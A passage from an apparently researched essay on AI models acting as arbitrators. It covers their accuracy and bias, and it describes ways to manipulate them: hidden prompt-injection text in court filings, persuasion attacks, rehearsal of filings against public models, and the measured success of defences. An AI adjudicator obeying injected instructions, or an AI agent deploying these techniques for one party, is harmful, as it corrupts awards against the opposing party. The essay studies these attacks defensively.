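*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up study, asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law governed a lawsuit over a car accident, a problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, half the versions of the problem used a fixed rule from Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used a looser standard from South Dakota, which pointed to the law of the state where both parties lived.

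Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that human judges chose the legally correct law in 52% of cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in all of them. Other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. If an arbitration clause calls for "an AI model" without naming one, the adjudicator's accuracy could therefore vary widely.

A loose standard gives judges some discretion, which they may use to avoid a result that seems unjust, so their 52% is not an ordinary error rate. GPT-5's training data may also have included the original experiment. Posner himself sees drawbacks as well as benefits in the model's consistency. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want students as judges.

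Rigidity is probably less of a drawback in disputes between two companies' agents, because the companies usually want the adjudicator to apply the contract they signed. But a rigid adjudicator's decisions depend heavily on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide on justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

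Suppose the data firm delivers the cleaned records an hour late because the retailer's server was down, and the contract says that late delivery forfeits the whole payment. Given these findings, a model told to apply the contract might well award the firm nothing, while one told to be fair might award it nearly everything. A human arbitrator would be more likely to award an amount in between. The wording of the instructions could therefore affect the outcome more than anything the parties submit.

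Many commercial disputes depend on what was reasonable, such as how many leftover duplicates a customer should tolerate. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with human participants on 25 such judgements and found that the models' answers generally tracked the human ones. This is encouraging, though ordinary people's views are a different standard from an experienced arbitrator's.

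The direct claim that AI matches human arbitrators comes from people selling an AI arbitrator. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that their system, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. An independent researcher could check its performance by giving Arbitrus and a group of human arbitrators the same hypothetical cases, as Farber and Bazerman did with human arbitrators alone.

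### Rerunning the same case

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested repeatability on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, which are much harder to decide than betting disputes. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, and changed the names to make other models less likely to recognise the cases. Three models were then each asked 20 times who should win each case, at temperature zero, the setting that should make their output most predictable.

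Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who lost his job for tossing a coin in a custody case.

These models are now well out of date, and cases that split an appeals court are closer than most commercial disputes. The Polymarket results look much better, but three runs are too few to reveal most of this variation. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all match 73% of the time, and 20 runs only 12% of the time.

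Designers can cheaply make decisions more repeatable by running the model many times and taking the majority result. If a model decides for the seller in 70% of runs, a single run gives the buyer a 30% chance of winning. Taking the majority of 21 runs cuts that chance to about 3%. The parties would have to fix the number of runs in advance, because otherwise the loser could keep asking for more.

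Taking the majority answer across repeated runs only makes the model give its usual answer more consistently. If that answer is wrong, the award will be wrong almost every time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which examines how models interpret legal language, calls inconsistency a reliability gap and incorrectness an epistemic gap. More computing time closes only the reliability gap.

Human decisions vary too, and Katz and Zamir found far less variability among the models' decisions than among people's. But the human variability they measured was between different people, so it is little evidence of whether a single arbitrator would decide the same case the same way twice.

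### Leaning towards one side

A model can favour one party without anyone intending it. Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have found that some graders favour whichever answer comes first, and some favour text from their own model family. It is less clear how strong these effects are with legal submissions.

The order in which a model reads the two sides matters because in most arbitration the claimant files first. If a model decided one case in ten for whichever side it read first, claimants would win all of those cases. Randomising the order would treat both sides equally on average but would leave a tenth of the awards to chance. Running the model twice, once in each order, is better because the adjudicator can pass the case to a person if the results differ.

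A preference for related models is harder to remove. If the data firm's agent and the adjudicator come from the same developer, the adjudicator may find the firm's submission more natural, and it may also overlook a mistake that it would have made itself. The parties can choose a model that neither of them uses, or have another model rewrite both submissions in the same plain style. Rewriting can lose something important, so each side should be able to check the new version, much as parties can comment on the AI Arbitrator's summaries. (A party can also exploit these biases on purpose, which is a different problem.)

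Some models are biased towards one kind of outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared bail recommendations from Meta's Llama 3 with a human judge's decisions. The model recommended unnecessary cash bail more often and was less accurate overall. Llama 3 is an old model, but the same bias in a newer adjudicator would consistently favour either claimants or respondents.

Two models can also lean in very different directions. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 decisions about whether to breach a contract. GPT-5 advised breach every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9% of cases. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages, and the two models seem to take opposite sides. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI, and advising a client is different from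 ruling between two parties. Even so, a company that expected to breach its contracts would have reason to care which model decided its disputes.

### Do panels help?

A panel of different models could correct errors that rerunning one model cannot. If three adjudicators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority decision is right 97.2% of the time. If they share all their errors, the panel is no more accurate than a single member. If they all give the same answer in half of all cases and err independently in the other half, the panel is right 93.6% of the time.

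The available measurements suggest that different models often depart from the court in the same cases. In the split appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o sided with the court 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 53% of the time. If their departures from the court were independent, the two models would have agreed in about half the cases, but they agreed in 79%. The summaries may have tilted some cases towards one side, or similar training may have given the models similar views.

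The models' inconsistencies overlapped much less. All three models contradicted themselves on only 24 of the 500 cases, compared with about 12 expected by chance. So a panel should reduce random variation fairly well but do less to correct mistakes its members share.

Newer and larger tests have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models, including 305 multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. On these, the models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model.

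Weak models can make a majority vote less accurate, but they don't explain this result by themselves. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time, roughly the middle of the range, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate or share a developer or base architecture. A designer who picks the three highest-scoring models could therefore get a panel that is less diverse than it looks. Under majority vote, two independent models at 90% accuracy and an independent third at only 70% reach 93.6%, the same as three 90% models that act as a single model half the time and independently otherwise.

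Designers can measure how much models' errors overlap before choosing which models to use. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compare this with the agreement expected from the other models' answers, to distinguish a real link between the two models from a question that misleads all of them.

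Agreement among three AI arbitrators can be less reassuring than agreement among three people, because models tend to agree with one another anyway. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked people and models to predict them, which is close to what an arbitrator does when a contract is silent. People disagreed with one another much more than models did, even across different model families and prompts. This consistency does make a model's answer easier to predict.

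### What does a human signature add?

A human signature helps an award survive in court, but its effect on accuracy depends on how well the person reviews the draft before signing. Suppose the model's drafts are right 90% of the time. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes and wrongly changes 2% of the correct drafts raises accuracy to 93.2%. If the reviewer corrects only a tenth of the mistakes and makes the same number of wrong changes, accuracy falls to 89.2%.

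Review becomes harder to justify as models improve. If the draft were right 97% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changed 2% of correct drafts would have to catch about 65% of the mistakes to break even. The reviewer would also find it hard to stay alert, because most of the drafts would be correct.

The mistakes can also be hard to see. When Manrique and colleagues asked models for written answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Scores for how well an answer addressed the question were negatively correlated with correctness (−0.46). Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist. The models had no internet access, so a tool connected to a legal database should do better. But Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial tools of that kind still answered 17–33% of questions incorrectly.

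Experienced readers can catch errors in AI-written judgments if they read closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The human examiners found serious errors of legal logic and procedure, and one remarked that a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A model that graded the same answers gave higher marks than the examiners did, so a second model may be a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

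Some arbitrators and judges don't check AI output before relying on it. The Quebec arbitrator signed an award with invented authorities, and Manrique and colleagues note that judges in several countries have pasted unverified text from AI tools into their decisions. These cases don't show how often this happens. The American Arbitration Association could find out by slipping drafts with known errors into its arbitrators' practice cases and counting how many of the errors they catch.

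Reading the model's reasons closely may not be enough either, because, as Posner warned in his lecture, those reasons may not be what produced its decision. A reviewer could approve a sound argument for an award that the model reached some other way. As a safeguard, the arbitrator could form a provisional view from the file before opening the model's draft. This makes the two opinions more independent, but it uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

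Sending only the close cases to a person would be cheaper. Posner favours human involvement in those cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If the adjudicator had run each case 20 times and referred every split result to an arbitrator, the arbitrator would have seen about 11% of the appeals that Claude 3.5 decided in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test. This would miss errors the model makes consistently, so the arbitrator would also need to check a random sample of the unanimous cases.

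## How can a party manipulate an AI adjudicator?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests in which nobody was trying to mislead the model. A party with 100 units at stake has a reason to try. It can hide instructions in its filings, word its arguments to suit the model, submit selective or invented evidence, pad the file, or rehearse its case on a copy of the adjudicator. It may also be able to influence which rules apply. Manipulation differs from bribing or controlling the adjudicator because the adjudicator stays honest.

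### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the parties' filings as one stream of text. A party may therefore be able to influence the decision by putting text that looks like an instruction into its filing. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Litigants have already tried prompt injection. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut court, hid tiny white text in a filing that told any AI reading it to side with him. According to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026), the ruling against him on 6 August 2026 appears to be the first in the US to penalise such an attack on a court. But the court doesn't use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so the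 case is not evidence that the attack works.

Some Brazilian courts use AI tools. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that one court fined two lawyers for an invisible command telling its AI not to challenge their petition. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) also mentions ethical and criminal investigations. Courts can punish only the attempts they discover, so these cases are little evidence of how many other attempts succeeded.

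In laboratory tests of six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, hidden text could change the answers even to sums as simple as 1 + 2. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put the sums into PDF files along with an invisible instruction to give a particular answer.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of models that judge other text. In one of these studies, injected instructions succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against models that anyone can download, and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are both now old. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a range of 25–46% for the same two models, with margins of error of 6 to 7 points.

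Restricting what an adjudicator can output seems to help it resist injected instructions. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, answers only with a probability, an option or a score. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) reports that injected instructions steer just 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target.

### Persuasion without new facts

The same model is much easier to persuade than to command. Wang and colleagues had a language model write short comments arguing for a wrong answer. The comments could reinterpret a fact already in the record, add a step of reasoning, propose another reading of the question or make a wrong option look better supported. A second model discarded any comment that added a fact. Since neither the facts nor the question had changed, any switch away from a correct answer was a mistake.

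The comments changed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions, or 34.7%. An independent check confirmed that in 65 of these cases, the comments added no facts and broke none of the experiment's other rules. The comments changed 47–67% of the correct decisions made by five other models of the same type.

Manipulation was confirmed to have worked in 60% of cases where Jev had to judge a long story as a whole, but in only 18% of cases where it answered a yes-or-no question about a passage. Proposing a different reading of the question's criterion worked best. In the data-cleaning dispute, for example, the data firm's agent might argue that two entries for one customer don't count as duplicates because their phone numbers differ.

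Lawyers routinely make arguments like this, and it is not usually considered manipulation. But an opponent can normally reply, and this experiment had no opponent, so the 34.7% figure is probably higher than a party could achieve against an equally skilled agent. It may not be too high for a strong agent facing a weak one. When Wang and colleagues used a more capable model to do the writing, confirmed successes on a smaller set of 59 cases rose from 34% to 58%.

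Some aspects of presentation can sway a model even though they have nothing to do with argument. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted models' preferences by up to 98%, though the typical effect was smaller. The models were judging whether answers were safe, so an apology may have looked like a refusal to do something harmful.

Al Masoud and colleagues report that models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 accepted nearly empty answers as correct up to 80–90% of the time. Some of these answers were a single punctuation mark, and others only announced that reasoning would follow. This happened because the models tended to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given. Researchers almost eliminated the problem by training a judge on such empty openings labelled as wrong. Adjudicators can apparently be trained to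 reject known tricks of this kind, but the same researchers could also generate new ones automatically.

### Selected evidence, invented evidence and padding

A party can mislead an adjudicator without making a false statement. Suppose 3% of the 10,000 cleaned records are duplicates. If the retailer's agent draws 20 random samples of 100 records, it has close to an even chance of finding one with at least seven duplicates. It can then submit only that sample, and every number in its filing will be true. The best protection is for the adjudicator to draw the sample itself or count all the records, because it cannot learn about the other 19 samples from the filing, however carefully it reads.

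Invented evidence is more effective than argument alone. Wang and colleagues also ran an earlier attack that allows new facts, and it changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions. The added text contained new facts in 99 of the 125 successful attacks. It is reasonable for a judge to change its decision in response to new facts, so better reasoning is no defence against this attack, and someone has to check whether the facts are true.

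Large filings can bury an important document and make it expensive for the other side to respond. An AI adjudicator can read them cheaply, but irrelevant text may still affect its judgment. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested PAI-Judge, a commercial scoring service from Alibaba. They added irrelevant text of different lengths to a flawed answer they had already tuned to score well. Its overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10. With a second version of the service, the score dropped to about 1 at some lengths. The test used a single answer, so it shows only that the problem can occur. It also suggests that padding is risky for a party that can't test it first.

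### Rehearsal

If the adjudicator is a publicly available model, a party can test its filing on a copy and revise it until it wins. Wang and colleagues' attack needed an average of 14 queries per success. At the reported half a cent per query for UMA's bot, that would be about 7 cents, plus the cost of writing the comments.

Rehearsing a filing is more useful when the adjudicator's decisions are repeatable. When Wang and colleagues reran the 75 changed decisions five more times, 72 came out the same way every time. This consistency stops a losing party from demanding a rerun, but it also means a manipulator can expect a filing that worked in private to work in the real case.

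Rehearsing an attack on a model other than the adjudicator is less reliable. Al Masoud and colleagues report that an attack tuned on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. In Li and colleagues' broader test, however, attacks that relied on a model's internal workings transferred poorly. Simple attacks with a fixed template worked better across judges.

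Arbitration providers may themselves supply a tool that parties can use to test their arguments. If the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator responds to wording the same way the real system does, a firm can use it to find the most effective wording as well as to decide whether to settle.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Li and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 13 models and found no steady improvement. The table gives averages over seven of the attacks. An attack counted as successful if it raised a poor answer's score by more than any real improvement in the answer would justify.

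| Judge | Attacks that succeeded | Average unjustified rise, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **JudgeLM-13B** | 62% | 1.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 71% | Less than 1.2 |
| **JudgeLM-7B** | 77% | 2.5 |
| **GPT-5** | 83% | 1.2 |
| **gpt-oss-120B** | 92% | 2.6 |

GPT-5 was fooled more often than the older GPT-4o, but usually not by much, and a 1.2-point rise in score will rarely make a bad case win. Larger models did better within one family (JudgeLM), but reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The test doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026, which could be more robust.

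Judges were harder to manipulate when they chose between two answers than when they scored one. In a translation task, the strongest attack raised a poor answer's score 95% of the time, but when the judges compared a poor answer with a good one, they failed to prefer the good one only 51% of the time, including any mistakes they would have made anyway. This is an argument for final-offer arbitration, in which the adjudicator also compares two options. The attacks' success also depended on the subject. On average, they led the judges to the wrong choice in 74% of comparisons of code summaries, but in only about 30% of those involving maths, logic or factual knowledge. An AI adjudicator should therefore be harder to manipulate in a dispute about duplicates in a database than in one about the value of a half-finished job.

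### When both sides manipulate

Suppose the winner of a dispute receives 100 units, and each side has a 50% chance of winning if neither manipulates the adjudicator. Manipulation costs 10 units. If only one side manipulates, its chance of winning rises to 80%. If both do, each side's chance stays at 50%. The seller's payoff comes first.

| | Buyer's agent is honest | Buyer's agent manipulates |
|---|---|---|
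| **Seller's agent is honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **Seller's agent manipulates** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If the buyer's agent is honest, the seller's agent gets 70 by manipulating and 50 by being honest. If the buyer's agent manipulates, the seller's agent gets 40 by manipulating too and 20 by being honest. Manipulating earns it 20 more either way, and the buyer's agent faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both manipulate and each gets 40 instead of the 50 they would get if both were honest.

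In both cases, manipulating adds 30 percentage points to an agent's chance of winning, a gain worth 30 units. If manipulation costs more than 30 units, honesty is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the dilemma ends.

Raising the cost of manipulation without raising it enough to deter the parties can leave both worse off. Suppose each side would get 35 by going to court, which is half of the 100, minus 15 in costs. If manipulation costs 10, both sides manipulate and get 40 each from arbitration, so they prefer it to court. If a new safeguard raises that cost to 20, both would still manipulate but get only 30 each, so they go to court instead. Reducing the gain from manipulation doesn't carry this risk, because the parties spend no more than before.

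Manipulation is also less worthwhile when less is at stake. With 30 units in dispute, it gains only 9, less than the 10 it costs. But software can reuse a trick, so a company that spends 10 units developing one and uses it in 100 disputes spends only 0.1 per dispute. It may then find even tiny claims worth manipulating, which would give companies with many disputes an advantage over occasional claimants.

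Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), found a similar pattern in a legal activity, hiring lawyers. They studied the New Jersey system that settled police and fire pay disputes by final-offer arbitration from 1978 to 1995. A side that hired a lawyer when its opponent had none improved its chances, but if both hired one, the results were much the same as if neither had. Over the years, nearly every side came to use a lawyer.

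The unions and towns expected to deal with each other for decades, which in theory should have helped them agree not to use lawyers. Repeated dealing may therefore not be enough to stop an arms race between AI agents. The comparison is imperfect because the lawyers seem to have done some good early on by moderating their clients' biased views, which hidden instructions would not do.

### Defences that reduce the gain

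Li and colleagues tested several defences on the translation task, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time when no defence was used. The last column shows the share of honest answers that the filter and the detector let through, and how well the other defences preserved the judge's normal scoring.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking up the text differently before the model reads it** | 17% | 30% |
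| **Filtering out passages with improbable wording** | 22% | 40% |
| **Using a second model as a detector** | 27% | 67% |
| **Separating instructions from submissions in a structured format** | 60% | 84% |
| **Putting markers around the submission** | 61% | 93% |

The defences that stopped most attacks also harmed honest cases the most. The structured format lowered the attacks' success rate by about 6 points compared with its own baseline, and the markers did not lower it at all. Labelling a party's text as evidence evidently doesn't stop it from influencing a model.

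Limiting what the parties can write should work better than labelling what they write. A form that asks for the number of records delivered, the delivery time and a link to the file leaves little room for hidden commands or clever wording. But it also makes it harder to report problems the designer didn't anticipate, such as records in a language the cleaning software can't process.

Wang and colleagues propose isolating the evidence more completely by asking the model to decide again without any text from untrusted sources and returning that second decision. This takes at most one extra query. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the system labels every source correctly, nothing an untrusted party writes can change the result. By comparison, telling the model to ignore outside opinions blocked 55% of known attacks but reduced successful attacks by only 30% once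 the attacker adapted.

In arbitration, the adjudicator can't trust either party. If it ignored what both of them wrote, it would have to decide from the contract, the delivered database and any neutral tests. This might be enough to count duplicates, but the adjudicator would also ignore a party that pointed out a real mistake. A court could then refuse to enforce the award because the loser had been unable to present its case. It would be safer to have the adjudicator decide the case both with and without the parties' arguments, and to send it to a human arbitrator if the two awards differ.

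Using a panel of models also reduces what a party gains from manipulation. Al Masoud and colleagues report that committees of seven varied models cut the success rate of attacks to 10–19%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks on a committee of three still succeeded 39% of the time, so three models may be too few.

### Penalties and the right to inspect

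A party pays a penalty for manipulation only if somebody detects it. In the game above, manipulating leaves a party 20 better off than honesty, so fines must average at least 20 per attempt to remove that advantage. The fine must therefore be at least 40 if the adjudicator catches half of all attempts, and at least 200, twice the amount in dispute, if it catches one in ten.

Automatic detection has a poor record. A survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes a 2024 study that tested three detectors with four open models. One detector checked whether a submission disrupted a test task with a known answer, and the other two looked for improbable wording. According to the survey's text, they missed between 40% and 100% of attacks, but a table in the survey gives the minimum as 70%.

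False alarms are just as damaging. Suppose a detector flags half of manipulated filings and a third of honest ones, and every flagged party is fined. The fine would have to be 120 to remove the incentive to manipulate. Manipulators would then pay 60 on average and honest parties 40, which would drive most honest parties away from arbitration. A person should therefore confirm a violation before a party is fined.

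People may be quite good at spotting hidden text if they can see the file. Bush and Gray report that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space in the Connecticut case while reading on paper. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* mentions only one penalty, the loss of Elliott's electronic-filing privileges, which would hardly deter a company with a large claim. Holland & Hart also advises lawyers to check their opponents' filings for invisible text.

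Opponents have the strongest reason to look for hidden text, and an AI agent can easily search every filing. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that Spader compared the hidden text to an improper private communication with the judge. Giving each side the exact file that the adjudicator reads, with time to respond, would largely solve this problem. Ashenfelter and colleagues similarly argue that if the other side could respond instantly, hiring a lawyer first would bring no advantage and there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

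The right to inspect rules out the confidential evidence described earlier, such as a secret server log that a party shows only to the adjudicator. As a compromise, a neutral program could check confidential files for hidden text. Converting every page to an image may also help. Guo and colleagues gave their models screenshots of two files, and none could detect the white text. Converting pages to images would not protect against visible but misleading arguments.

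### The price of secrecy

An arbitration provider could make rehearsal harder by not disclosing which model it uses, but this alone is weak protection. Li and colleagues could submit answers to PAI-Judge and see the scores even though they knew nothing about the model behind it. A provider would also have to restrict test runs and withhold detailed scores.

But honest parties would also find awards harder to predict, which pushes final offers further apart and makes the parties more likely to disagree about the probable award. And if the provider kept the model secret permanently, nobody outside could check it for bias.

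A better option may be to publish a list of, say, five models and draw one at random after both sides have filed. The parties could study all five and agree to the draw in advance. Suppose a trick tuned to one model raises a party's chance of winning by 30 percentage points under that model and has no effect on the others. In a dispute over 100 units, its average gain is only 6, less than the trick's cost of 10. But if the trick works half as well on the other four, the average gain is 18 and manipulation is profitable again. The draw therefore helps only if the models have different weaknesses.

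### Changing the rules instead of the verdict

A party that helps write the adjudicator's instructions may not need to manipulate its filings. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which small edits to a judge's written criteria reduced its accuracy on targeted questions by up to 27.9%. The judge still performed well on standard tests, and independent reviewers rated the biased criteria more highly than the originals. A retailer that drafts the arbitration clause for all its suppliers could bias the criteria in a similar way. Reading the criteria might not reveal the bias, so suppliers would have to test them on disputes like their own.

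A party can also influence the rules indirectly. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses data from games between 13 language models. In its analysis, Alice and Bob each choose a model to act for them, and a regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the models can exchange messages. The regulator works out the equilibrium under each set of rules and picks the set with the fairest result.

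In the paper's main example, four models are available at first. The regulator picks rules that give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Under those rules neither player uses the new model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

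Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 cases of this kind. In about a third of the cases where a new model made one player better off and the other worse off, neither player used it. Leaving the rules unchanged was unreliable, because the regulator's measure of success then got worse in about 40% of cases.

The same could happen in arbitration. Suppose the data firm publishes an agent that writes long, persuasive submissions, and the arbitration provider responds by limiting everyone to one page. If customers' complaints take longer to explain than the firm's defence, the firm benefits even if nobody uses the agent.

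These are simulations, and they don't show that any company has released a model for this purpose. They also assume that the regulator can calculate every equilibrium but can't exclude the new model. A platform that could exclude it would keep the original rules, and Alice would gain nothing by releasing it. But the platform would need a way to tell a poisoned apple from a useful new product, because excluding every new model would also protect the companies whose agents are already there.

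## Who can capture the adjudicator itself?

A party that can't fool an honest adjudicator may try to capture it, or bring it under its control, instead. It could bribe whoever runs the adjudicator, buy votes on a panel, get a friendly adjudicator appointed or influence how the model learns. The defences against manipulation do little against capture, because a captured adjudicator can read the evidence correctly and still decide for the side that controls it.

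### When capture pays

Capture is profitable when:

gain from wrong awards + gain from side bets > cost of control + chance of detection × penalty

A side bet is anything outside the dispute whose value depends on the award. On Polymarket it may be a literal bet. For a company it may be the share price or a set of similar claims. If 10,000 customers have the same complaint as the retailer, the data firm could sensibly spend far more than 100 units to win the first case.

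Suppose control costs 500, the chance of detection is 20% and the penalty is 1,000. The right-hand side is then 500 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 700. If each wrong award gains 40 and there are no side bets, capture is profitable once the attacker can obtain 18 wrong awards.

A fixed cost of control therefore limits how much a system can safely decide. In this example the limit is 700, whether the gains come from one large dispute or many small ones. An arbitration service that attracts more cases also becomes a better target, unless the cost of controlling it rises too. For the same reason, years of honest decisions on small disputes are weak evidence that a system can handle large ones.

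In a system where token-holders vote, the cost of control is the purchase price of the attacker's tokens minus their resale price. Suppose the tokens usually used to vote are worth 60 million, and an attacker buys just over half for about 30 million, though in practice such a large purchase would raise the price. The attacker forces through a false result, the token's price drops by 40%, and it sells its tokens for 18 million, losing 12 million. If it had also bought betting shares at 0.10 that pay 1 each under the false result, about 1.3 million spent on shares would be enough to cover the loss.

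The fall in price may be the attacker's only loss. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, points out that blockchain systems can resist attackers up to a certain size, but that an attack by someone big enough to succeed costs nothing under the system's own rules. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded the blockchain Ethereum.)

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would sign a deal by the end of the month giving the United States access to its rare earths. Ukraine had not signed one, but UMA's token-holders voted "Yes". According to The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon*, one actor with roughly 25% of the voting power allegedly forced this result in the $7 million market.

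A quarter of the votes can be enough to capture an adjudicator that decides by vote, because the holder needs only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Other voters may also side with a large holder they expect to win, to avoid the penalty for being in the minority.

It is less clear that this was a deliberate attack. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a reposted CoinDesk article, reports that one wallet held about 1.3 million tokens but that none of the participants seems to have made much money. The wallet's owner may have placed bets through untraced accounts, or may have misjudged the question.

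Polymarket paid no refunds. Malwa (2025) reports that the company admitted the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and stood by UMA's voting process. Polymarket also promised clearer rules.

The main rule change since then limits who can propose results. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed the Managed Optimistic Oracle for Polymarket, which lets only whitelisted addresses propose a result. The proposal passed on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month of enforcement than in the period before it. By November, the whitelist had 177 addresses.

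This reduces the number of votes but not a large holder's power to win one, because token-holders still decide disputes. The whitelist is also a new target for capture. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, manages the default list and can change it at its discretion. However, UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) says dispute resolution remains open, so someone who controlled the list could still face challenges to a false proposal.

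UMA voters still have conflicts of interest. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. No rule forbids this. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

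A voter with a bet may still vote honestly, and a small voter will rarely change the result. Risk Labs told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. But most voters are anonymous, so the Journal's figures are minimums.

The amounts at stake have also grown. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as permanent peace, in a market nearly 50 times the size of the minerals market. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation. Unless the cost of controlling the vote has risen as fast as the stakes, the system is closer than it was in 2025 to the point where controlling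 the vote is profitable.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

An attacker may not need to own any tokens. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the briber has to pay only if the attack fails.

Suppose the data firm did not finish its job, and voters must decide whether it did. Each voter who sides with the majority earns 10, and the rest earn nothing. The data firm promises to pay 11 to each voter who votes "finished", but only if the majority votes "not finished".

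| | Majority votes "not finished" | Majority votes "finished" |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote "not finished"** | 10 | 0 |
| **Vote "finished" without the promise** | 0 | 10 |
| **Vote "finished" with the promise** | 11 | 10 |

With the promised bribe, each voter earns more by voting "finished", whatever the others do. If all the voters reason this way, "finished" wins and the data firm pays nothing.

The firm does need enough money to make its promise believable, and it can lock that money in a blockchain contract. With 21 voters, at most ten can vote "finished" and still lose, so the firm needs 110. It gets this money back if the attack succeeds.

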